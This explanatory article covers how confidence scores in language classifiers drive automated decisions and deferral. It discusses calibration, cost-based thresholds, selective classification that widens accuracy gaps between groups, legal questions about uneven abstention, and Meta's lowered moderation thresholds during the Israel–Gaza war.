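# Risks of acting on uncertainty estimates in language processing systems: bias and overconfidence

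## How an uncertainty score becomes a decision

Many language processing systems attach a confidence score to each output, which is a number or phrase expressing how likely the output is to be right. A moderation tool might label a post as abusive with a score of 0.93, or a question-answering system might give a date and add that it is "fairly sure". Software or a person then uses the score to decide what happens next. In the simplest arrangement, the operator picks a confidence threshold, and the system acts on its own if the score is above it. Otherwise the system abstains, which usually means that the item goes to a person (deferral). Researchers call the wider subject uncertainty quantification.

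No language system is right every time, but one that flagged its likely mistakes could still be useful for the rest. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier that reads eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although the classifier would label both "healthy". They also warn that uncertainty scores can create a false sense of confidence.

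### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A text classifier similarly computes a probability for each label in a fixed list. It first computes a raw number for each label (a logit), and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the top label serves as the confidence score. For an answer of several tokens, multiplying the token probabilities together would tend to give longer answers lower scores. A common fix is to use the geometric mean instead, and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36, and their geometric mean is the cube root of that, about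 0.71.

Such a number also depends on the text in front of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. The average score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt. The scores were below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the full prompt. A developer who rewords a prompt may therefore also change what a threshold of 0.7 means.

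Another way to get a score is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most frequent answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the score is 0.6. This works even where a commercial service hides the token probabilities, though ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Answers have to be counted by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a wrong fact can repeat it in all ten samples and score 1.0.

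The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to give high, round numbers and hedge less than people do. The stated confidence is itself generated text and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

### What the scores drive

Most commonly, a system uses a threshold on the score to choose between acting automatically and deferring. In content moderation, for example, software may remove posts with high scores and queue doubtful ones for staff. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a wider range of pipelines that use confidence to decide how much computation an item gets or whether to switch to a fallback.

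Other products leave the decision to the user. They show the score next to the answer, or they show a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one a chosen proportion of the time. No threshold is applied to the score, so users must judge for themselves how far to rely on a number that may be wrong.

Developers can also use scores to train models. They can keep a model's high-scoring answers and train on them as if a person had checked them. They can also train on the scores themselves. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication* describes training models to generate confidence statements that match how often their own sampled answers agree. Either way, errors in the scores carry over into the next version of the model.

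### Two properties of a good score

A score is calibrated if confidence agrees with accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Overconfidence is confidence higher than the accuracy observed at that level of confidence. With c for the score and Y for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), calibration requires

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every score p that the system gives.

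No finite test can check this at every value of p, so evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, and acc and conf the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Take 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 85% of them are right. Forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 65% of those are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Note that the first group is overconfident and the second underconfident, which the total conceals. The result also shifts with the way the evaluator cuts the bins.

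An average over all items can conceal large differences between types of item. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.368, about half its error on harmless items (0.730) and far above its error on harmful ones (0.030).

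The other property is discrimination of errors, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A system can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two properties. A system that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 30% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so any threshold either accepts everything or rejects everything. A second system, also right 30% of the time, gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every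 wrong answer 0.98. Its ECE is very poor, at about 0.68, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.985 removes every error.

The Brier score, the average of (c − Y)², depends on both properties, and lower is better. The system that always reports 30% gets 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is what one gets from knowing only the overall accuracy. A calibrated confidence score that also separated easy items from hard ones would get a lower Brier score.

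Two further quantities describe a system with a threshold most directly. Coverage is the share of items that the system handles itself, and selective error is the error rate among those items. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is better than random, also lowers selective error. Plotting selective error against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal system that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. An ideal system with 80% accuracy makes no errors up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage it has to accept some wrong answers, and its selective error is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%. A system with the same accuracy that defers at random has a selective error of 20% at every level of coverage.

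In Hu's tests of moderators, calibration was a misleading guide to this curve. OLMo-2-7B was better calibrated than Gemma-2-9B (an ECE of 0.127 against 0.168). But when each model deferred the half of the items on which it was least confident, Gemma's error rate on the remainder fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's was still 24.7%. Part of that gap arose because OLMo made more mistakes to begin with, but deferral also improved its error rate the least of the six models. Calibration was also a misleading guide to which score to use. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model, but token probabilities were better for deciding which items to defer.

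### Setting the threshold

If the score can be trusted, the right threshold follows from costs. The rule goes back to work on character recognition, and its usual reference is Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, E the cost of a wrong automatic decision and R the cost of a human review. A right automatic decision costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and review costs R whatever p is. Acting is cheaper when

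(1 − p) × E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R/E.

If an error is 10 times as bad as a review, the system should act only when confidence exceeds 0.9. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

The derivation assumes that the reviewer never errs. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, review costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the threshold drops to 0.85. The derivation also assumes that all errors cost the same, which is rarely true. Lin and colleagues contrast software that opens the wrong file with software that emails the wrong recipient. The two errors may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo. The general version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives each kind of mistake its own cost. The system picks the label with the lowest expected cost and defers when that cost exceeds the cost of deferring.

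All of this assumes that p is the true probability. If the scores are overconfident, items scored just above 0.9 might be right only 80% of the time. The system would still act on them, and each automatic decision would cost 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, twice the cost of the review it avoided. The operator's projected costs would look fine because the scores imply an average cost slightly below 1 per item. The extra cost would appear only when somebody checked outcomes, and no reviewer looks at the automatic decisions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) made the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class.

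Some miscalibration does no harm here. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold an item falls. With a threshold of 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Estimates need to be accurate near the threshold, but ECE can be low even when they are badly off there, because it averages over all levels of confidence.

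### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Overconfidence is common enough that developers routinely correct for it. Guo and colleagues traced part of it to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do so. Language models have another source of overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that these models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make calibration worse.

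Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence. With two labels and T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a fresh set of labelled examples. For two labels, Platt scaling passes the logit z through σ(az + b), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a probability, and the slope a and offset b are fitted. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro have since found the idea in a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox.

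Temperature scaling works well for a method with only one adjustable number. Guo and colleagues used it to cut ECE from 6.63% to 1.84% on a two-label set of film reviews, and from 8.02% to 4.11% on news articles in 20 categories. It did not help on a set of Reuters articles, where ECE was already below 1%. Hu's six moderators were very overconfident and needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, which reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Fitting the temperature on a small labelled set is risky because the model may happen to make no mistakes on it. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which pushes every confidence to 100%.

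However, temperature scaling cannot turn a poor ranking into a good one. With two labels, it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If staff have time to review the 500 least certain items of the day, they get the same 500 items, and the same errors remain among the rest. Recalibration does change how many items clear a fixed threshold. At T = 2, an item needs an original score of about 0.988 to reach an adjusted score of 0.90, so a system with a threshold of 0.90 defers more items. This can be well worthwhile because it corrects the cost calculation above, but the operator could get the same result by raising the original threshold to 0.988.

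With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how items rank, a small exception that Rabanser and Papernot discuss. An item with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 ranks just above one with 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. At T = 2, their top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.45, so the order flips. Such changes had little effect in their image-classification experiments, where temperature scaling improved ECE but barely changed the distance from the ideal curve. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking because it added new information about which items were hard.

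### When there is no single right answer

So far an answer has been either right or wrong, but language is often ambiguous. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, give the example of the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli, who described *canali* on Mars in 1877. The Italian word can mean either "canals" or "channels". It reached English readers as "canals", and speculation about Martian irrigation followed. When a translation system splits its probability between the two words, the split may reflect a real ambiguity in the text, or too little Italian in the system's training data.

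Disagreement among people raises the same problem. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of a classifier's probabilities. A probability of 0.6 for "hateful" can mean that the classifier's label is right in 60% of such cases, or that 60% of people would call this particular post hateful. Papers use both readings, often while describing calibration in nearly the same words, but one set of probabilities cannot represent both. Calibration tests normally assume a single correct label per item, so a classifier that accurately reproduces a split among annotators may score poorly.

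In principle, comparing several models can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose ten models each give "hateful" a probability of 0.5 for a post. The models agree that the label is uncertain, and more training data of the same kind would not settle it. Suppose instead that five models give a probability of 1 and five give 0. The average is again 0.5, but the models disagree, and better data might resolve the disagreement. A company that runs a single language model has only one set of probabilities and cannot make this comparison directly.

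Ambiguity and missing knowledge call for different responses. Lin and colleagues match ambiguity in a request with a clarifying question, and missing knowledge with a search for the fact or deferral to someone who has it. A threshold on a single score triggers the same response to both. Sending a disputed post to one moderator, for example, produces a decision based on one person's reading without resolving the dispute.

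### Bias and overconfidence

In a system that acts on scores, bias means that errors, delays or loss of service fall unevenly on groups of people. It can arise even when the score passes every overall test. Suppose a moderation system gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.92 and decides 920 of them correctly, so calibration at that level is perfect. The system is right on 95% of the 800 posts from speakers of one dialect, but on only 80% of the 200 posts from speakers of another. With the costs used earlier, an automatic decision costs 0.5 on average for the first group and 2 for the second, but the threshold of 0.9 allows automatic decisions for both. Lower scores can also hurt a group without any wrong decisions, if its members' posts or applications are repeatedly held for review.

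Overconfidence leads an operator to automate decisions that a person should have made, or leads a reader to accept an answer they should have checked. Recalibration reduces overconfidence on data like the labelled set that the developers used, but the correction may not hold in use. Slang changes, a product opens in a new country, or a news event fills the queue with posts unlike last month's. Such a difference between the data used to produce a score or set a threshold and the data the system processes in use is called a distribution shift. Rudner and Toner stress that calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee calibration after a distribution shift, and that in most cases nobody can know in advance what the unexpected situations will be.

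## Text classifiers that abstain: fewer errors on average, wider gaps between groups

A classifier that abstains when unsure usually makes fewer mistakes on the items it still handles. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They found that it mainly helped groups that already had high accuracy, even though groups with low accuracy contribute more than their share of the mistakes. In one dataset, abstention lowered accuracy for the worst-served group.

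### The original experiments

Two of the datasets consist of text. CivilComments has 448,000 comments on online articles, and a classifier labels each comment as toxic or not. Comments that mention Christianity are mostly harmless, so a model can learn to treat the mention as a sign of harmlessness. The link between the mention and the label is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that isn't the reason for the label. MultiNLI has 412,349 pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" and "nobody" often appear in contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to predict "contradiction" whenever one appears.

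The other three datasets contain images with similar misleading correlations. Hair colour is correlated with gender in the celebrity photos of CelebA, and bird type is correlated with background in Waterbirds. In the chest X-rays of CheXpert-device, fluid around the lung is correlated with the presence of a medical device, such as the chest drain doctors use to treat it.

Jones and colleagues grouped texts, not their authors, by each combination of correct label and spurious attribute, which gives six groups in MultiNLI and four in each of the other datasets. They called the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage the worst group. In CivilComments this tended to be toxic comments that mention Christianity, which made up only 2,446 of 269,038 training examples. Because every comment in that group is toxic, accuracy on it is the share that the model identifies as toxic. In MultiNLI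 the worst group tended to be neutral pairs with a negation word.

For the text tasks, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, and computed confidence in two ways. The first used the probability of the top label. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, ran the model ten times, each time switching off a random 10% of certain internal units, and assigned high confidence if the probability barely changed between runs.

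Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the worst groups gained much less:

- **MultiNLI.** When the model abstained on half of all pairs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
- **CivilComments, Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.** Worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A summary that the researchers wrote for the Stanford AI Lab adds that it never gained more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy.
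- **CelebA.** Accuracy on the worst group, blond men, fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the model was about a photo in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

Both ways of computing confidence gave this pattern, and dropout did slightly worse.

### Why confident errors survive the threshold

The gaps can be explained by each prediction's margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. For two labels, Jones and colleagues define confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the top label. Confidence is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 1.1 at p = 0.9. With a threshold τ, the system answers wrongly on items with a margin of −τ or less, answers rightly on items with a margin of τ or more, and abstains on the rest. Raising the threshold therefore removes the items with margins closest to 0 first.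 This helps a group whose errors have margins near 0, but the worst groups had many errors with large negative margins, where the model was confident and wrong.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a moderation system labels 800 posts from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. It abstains when the probability of its top label is below a threshold.

| Threshold | Larger group, right / wrong | Accuracy | Smaller group, right / wrong | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
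|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 / 80 | 90% | 120 / 80 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 660 / 40 | 94% | 70 / 50 | 58% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 500 / 10 | 98% | 30 / 30 | 50% | 93% |

The results in the last column look good, but in the smaller group the threshold of 0.9 removes 90 of the 120 right answers and only 50 of the 80 wrong ones. Most of the right answers in that group had low confidence scores, while many of the errors had high ones. In the larger group, the threshold removes 70 of the 80 errors.

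Jones and colleagues compared real systems with a benchmark that keeps the same total number of right and wrong answers but picks them at random from all groups. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.9 keeps 63% of all right answers and 25% of all wrong ones. Applying those shares to the smaller group would leave about 76 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an accuracy of 79% rather than 50%. The real systems also fell well short of this benchmark on their worst groups.

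### When accuracy must rise or fall

Jones and colleagues also proved a theorem about the direction of the change. Let F(m) be the share of a group's items with a margin of at most m. At threshold τ, accuracy on the items that the system handles is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

The theorem assumes that the margins have a density f, that this density is symmetric about its mean μ, and that F is left-log-concave, meaning that log F is concave to the left of μ. Normal distributions qualify, and so do some two-peaked ones. Under these assumptions,

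- if A(0) ≥ 1/2, then A(τ) increases with τ;
- if A(0) < 1/2, then A(τ) decreases with τ.

Abstention helps a group at every threshold if the model is right at least half the time on that group when it answers everything, and hurts the group at every threshold otherwise. As a classifier abstains more, its average accuracy could therefore rise steadily while its accuracy on a group where it starts at 45% steadily falls.

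The proof compares two rates. A slightly higher threshold removes a fraction f(−τ)/F(−τ) of the remaining errors and a fraction f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)) of the remaining right answers, per unit of threshold. Accuracy rises if errors disappear at the higher rate. By symmetry, the rate for right answers equals f/F at the point 2μ − τ. Log-concavity means that f/F shrinks as one moves right towards μ. If accuracy starts at 50% or more, μ is at least 0, so −τ lies to the left of 2μ − τ and errors disappear at least as fast as right answers. (Thresholds below μ need one extra step.)

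Real margins are often skewed, and the 50% rule can then fail. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50% accuracy, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, so their accuracy rose and then fell as the model abstained more. The smaller group in the table also breaks the rule, starting at 60% and declining. The theorem extends to skews that push in the same direction as the starting accuracy, but not to these cases.

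A group can also improve and still fall further behind the others. Jones and colleagues proved that if the worst group's margins follow a log-concave distribution with the same shape as everyone else's but shifted lower, the group does not beat the group-blind benchmark at any threshold. CheXpert-device roughly fits this description.

### What newer models show

BERT is far weaker than current language models, so the sizes of these effects are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem has persisted in newer models. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. They set a single threshold for each model to keep its error rate below 10%, and the average error rate was 5–7%. But when they sorted the questions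 into easy, medium and hard, the error rate in the worst group exceeded 10% in 70–96% of repeated trials.

The overall error rate also became unreliable when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. Qwen's overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. This was partly because they had defined "hard" by Qwen's own low confidence. When they used another model's confidence to define difficulty, Qwen's error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% of trials.

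These groups are levels of difficulty, not groups of people, and all three models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Studies of other kinds of system support the same conclusion. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) examined uneven abstention in models that match images to text and found that the effect of switching confidence scores depended on the dataset. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports gaps between languages under a single threshold.

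However, the weakest group doesn't always have the most abstentions. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied software that predicts from a student's earlier answers whether they will answer the next maths question correctly. The software deferred its most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher. The deferral rate ranged from 16% to 23% across four bands of student ability and was lowest, at 16–17%, for the weakest students. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The study used a single dataset, though, and similar rates of abstention don't show that accuracy improved equally in every band.

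### Training for equal accuracy

Since the trouble grows with the accuracy gap at full coverage, an obvious remedy is to close that gap before adding a threshold. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a model neglect a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g),

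so training concentrates on whichever group is doing worst.

When Jones and colleagues retrained their models this way, accuracy at full coverage varied much less across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst groups at about the same rate as the group-blind benchmark, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Two MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy at very low coverage. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found 17 mislabeled in the dataset, so many of the apparent errors may not have been errors.

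The main drawback is that every training example needs a group label. Developers have to know in advance which groups matter, and any group they don't list gets no protection. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes methods for fair abstention, which typically check only broad groups and can miss gaps between smaller subgroups.

### Scores that mean the same thing in every group

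Another remedy works on the scores. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, train a classifier to satisfy a condition called sufficiency. Let Φ(x) be the model's internal representation of a text x, D the group and Y the correct label. For any two groups a and b, sufficiency requires

P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = a) = P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = b).

The model's representation of a text should capture enough that knowing the group adds no information about the correct label. A developer can then convert the model's output into a score that is calibrated within every group. Lee and colleagues proved that raising the threshold on such a score increases accuracy in every group. Intuitively, if answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time in every group, then discarding low-scoring answers removes the least accurate ones in every group.

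*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* approximates the sufficiency condition by training a separate classifier for each group on top of the shared representation. It adds a penalty whenever a group's own classifier predicts its labels better than a randomly chosen group's classifier does. The paper reports smaller disparities on four datasets, including CivilComments. But Peters, Crosbie and colleagues (2022) published *[¬Re] Reproducing 'Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency'*, whose negation sign suggests that they could not fully reproduce the results.

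The guarantee also leaves out groups that matter for moderation. It covers "comments that mention Christianity", but not "toxic comments that mention Christianity", because the correct label is part of that definition. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 comments a 5% probability of being toxic and another 100 a 70% probability. It labels the 1,000 as harmless, missing 50 toxic comments, and the 100 as toxic, catching 70. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it labels only the 1,000. Among the comments it labels, accuracy rises from 93% to 95%, but the share of toxic comments it catches falls from 58% to zero.

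Calibration within groups doesn't equalise accuracy above a threshold either. If one group's accepted scores cluster around 0.99 and another's around 0.91, their error rates will be about 1% and 9%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives an algorithm that turns calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions that also satisfy sufficiency, by making some of the decisions at random.

### A separate error budget for each group

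The most direct approach is to enforce the same maximum error rate in every group. Salem and colleagues do this by giving each group its own threshold. They use labelled examples to find the most permissive threshold at which they can be confident that the group's error rate is below 10%. They allow a total 5% chance of being wrong, divided among the groups so that the guarantee can hold for all of them at once.

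Small groups are hard to certify this way. If the model makes no errors on n labelled examples, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Bringing this limit below 10% takes 29 error-free examples. If the 5% chance of a wrong limit is split evenly across five groups, each group needs 44. When a group has too few examples, the method uses the threshold of a broader group.

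For Qwen and Llama, no group exceeded the budget in any of 500 trials. This required a large drop in coverage, from 85% to 48% of questions for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Coverage for Gemma, whose confidence scores were less useful, fell from 29% to 8%.

Salem and colleagues checked how much of the improvement came from the separate thresholds. They gave each model a single, stricter threshold, set so that the model answered the same share of questions as it did under the group-by-group method. In most tests this protected the worst group about as well, so most of the benefit had come from answering fewer questions. However, the group-by-group method finds a safe level of coverage automatically, and the single threshold was set using that level.

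### Equal error is not equal service

An error budget counts only the questions the system answers, so a group for which the system always abstains has no errors and automatically meets the budget. Salem and colleagues say that, under the same budget, a group with a structurally higher error rate will always get fewer answers.

In the invented table, a limit of 10% errors per group would let the system handle all 800 posts from the larger group. No threshold brings the smaller group's error rate below 40%, so staff would have to review all 200 of its posts. The operator could instead aim for similar coverage by setting the threshold at 0.9 for the larger group and 0.7 for the smaller. The system would then handle 64% of the larger group's posts with a 2% error rate, and 60% of the smaller group's posts with a 42% error rate. Only a better model or better data for the smaller group would allow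 both equal error rates and equal coverage at a useful level.

Sahoo and colleagues show that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. If one group's texts are harder for the model, a score that meets this condition cannot reflect that difference. Adding random noise to the scores can also even out coverage, but it makes the ranking worse, so they compare any apparent improvement with what noise alone would achieve. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found a related trade-off for prediction sets, where separate thresholds protect the worst group's set coverage but make the sets larger.

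The harm from lower coverage depends on what happens after the system abstains. Prompt, careful human review may well be better than an automatic answer, but a long wait or a rushed review may be worse.

### When abstention may be unlawful

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ask whether uneven abstention could amount to discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Their examples are credit decisions and predictions of reoffending, but their legal argument concerns the abstention threshold, so it would also apply to a text classifier used for similar decisions. In their setting, a person always makes the final decision but sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident. If the model has less data about some groups, their members' cases are more often decided without a prediction, which may be slower and less consistent.

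Sargeant and colleagues think direct discrimination is unlikely, because uncertainty has many causes and is too loose a proxy for a characteristic like race or sex. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It requires a rule that applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and a threshold can be such a rule. The operator can still defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrong decisions. It would need evidence that people decide uncertain cases better without the model, and it would have to explain why a less harmful option, such as recalibration or separate thresholds for groups, would not be enough.

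Sargeant and colleagues favour an alternative called "selective friction", in which the reviewer always sees the prediction, but a yellow flag marks it when the model is uncertain. Everyone goes through the same process. They consider this easier to justify legally, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. A reviewer may ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to reject an applicant whom the model had tentatively predicted to be a good risk. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that are already better off.

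A flag that only signals uncertainty gives a reviewer little to check. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also withholds confident predictions if they look unfair, and gives the reviewer the reasons. It checks whether the person belongs to a subgroup that the classifier tends to treat badly, then compares the prediction with outcomes for similar people in other groups. However, the system reverses some predictions by itself when they seem both unfair and uncertain.

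Public bodies in the UK also have a duty to look for such problems before they deploy a system. In a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found a breach because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and the court did not require proof that it was. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body is unlikely to meet this duty if it buys a system without asking the supplier about calibration within groups.

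## Lowered moderation thresholds at Meta during the Israel–Gaza war

Meta uses classifier scores to decide which Facebook and Instagram posts and comments to remove or hide without human review. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on both platforms. Meta responded by lowering the confidence scores required for automatic action. The change caught more harmful material but made mistakes more likely. An earlier review had suggested that the classifiers were less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects.

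### What Meta changed

The fullest account comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. In December 2023 it published two decisions on the war, *Al-Shifa Hospital* and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. According to the Board, Meta had lowered the thresholds for automatically removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying. Meta intended the change to be temporary, but it had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. Neither decision gives the thresholds as numbers.

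The best-known figures concern a milder step, hiding comments. They come from *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, an October 2023 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell. US senator Elizabeth Warren cited them in a letter to Meta that December. According to the Journal, Meta normally hid a comment when its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After the attack, Meta cut this threshold to 40% in part of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Instagram moves a hidden comment to the bottom of the comments section, where readers must click to see it.

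Meta also withheld some penalties to offset the extra mistakes. A removal normally adds a "strike" to the user's account, and repeated strikes can lead to restrictions or suspension. Meta stopped adding strikes for videos removed because they matched one in a bank of known violations. The Board doesn't describe similar relief for people whose posts Meta removed because of a classifier's score.

### Why a lower threshold costs some speakers more

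Lowering a threshold from 0.80 to 0.25 affects only the comments that score between those two values, which the system now hides instead of leaving visible. Some of these comments break the rules and the rest are harmless, so the system misses fewer violations but wrongly hides more comments. The balance between these effects depends on how well the classifier separates harmful comments from harmless ones.

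All the counts in the following table are invented. The 1,000 comments posted in each of two languages include 100 that break the rules. The classifier had plenty of training data in language A and little in language B.

| Threshold | A: violations hidden | A: harmless comments hidden | B: violations hidden | B: harmless comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 86 | 30 | 62 | 90 |
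| 0.25 | 95 | 50 | 80 | 200 |

In language A, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.25 catches 25 more violations and hides 40 more harmless comments, or 1.6 for each extra violation caught. In language B, it catches 40 more violations and hides 180 more harmless comments, or 4.5 for each extra violation. At the lowest threshold, 34% of the hidden comments in language A are harmless, compared with 71% in language B. Speakers of language B also see more abuse, because the system misses more violations in their language at every threshold.

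The classifier gives many more comments in language B a middling score (220 between 0.25 and 0.80, against 65 in language A), so a lower threshold affects more comments in that language. The scores in language B are also overconfident. Of the 128 comments that score between 0.25 and 0.40, only 18 (14%) break the rules. Recalibration would correct the overconfidence, but the classifier would still be worse at separating comments that break the rules from those that don't in language B than in language A.

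### The Arabic and Hebrew classifiers

Meta had reason to expect such a gap. After the Oversight Board called for an independent examination, the consultancy BSR had reviewed Meta's conduct during an earlier outbreak of violence in May 2021. In its 2022 report, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the training labels came from human reviewers who did not always understand it, so the classifiers were likely to reproduce the reviewers' mistakes.

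BSR's report is weaker evidence than a test of the classifiers would be. BSR published no error rates and wrote that nobody should treat the report as an audit. It also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so different violation rates might explain part of the gap. BSR found no sign that Meta had intended to treat the groups differently.

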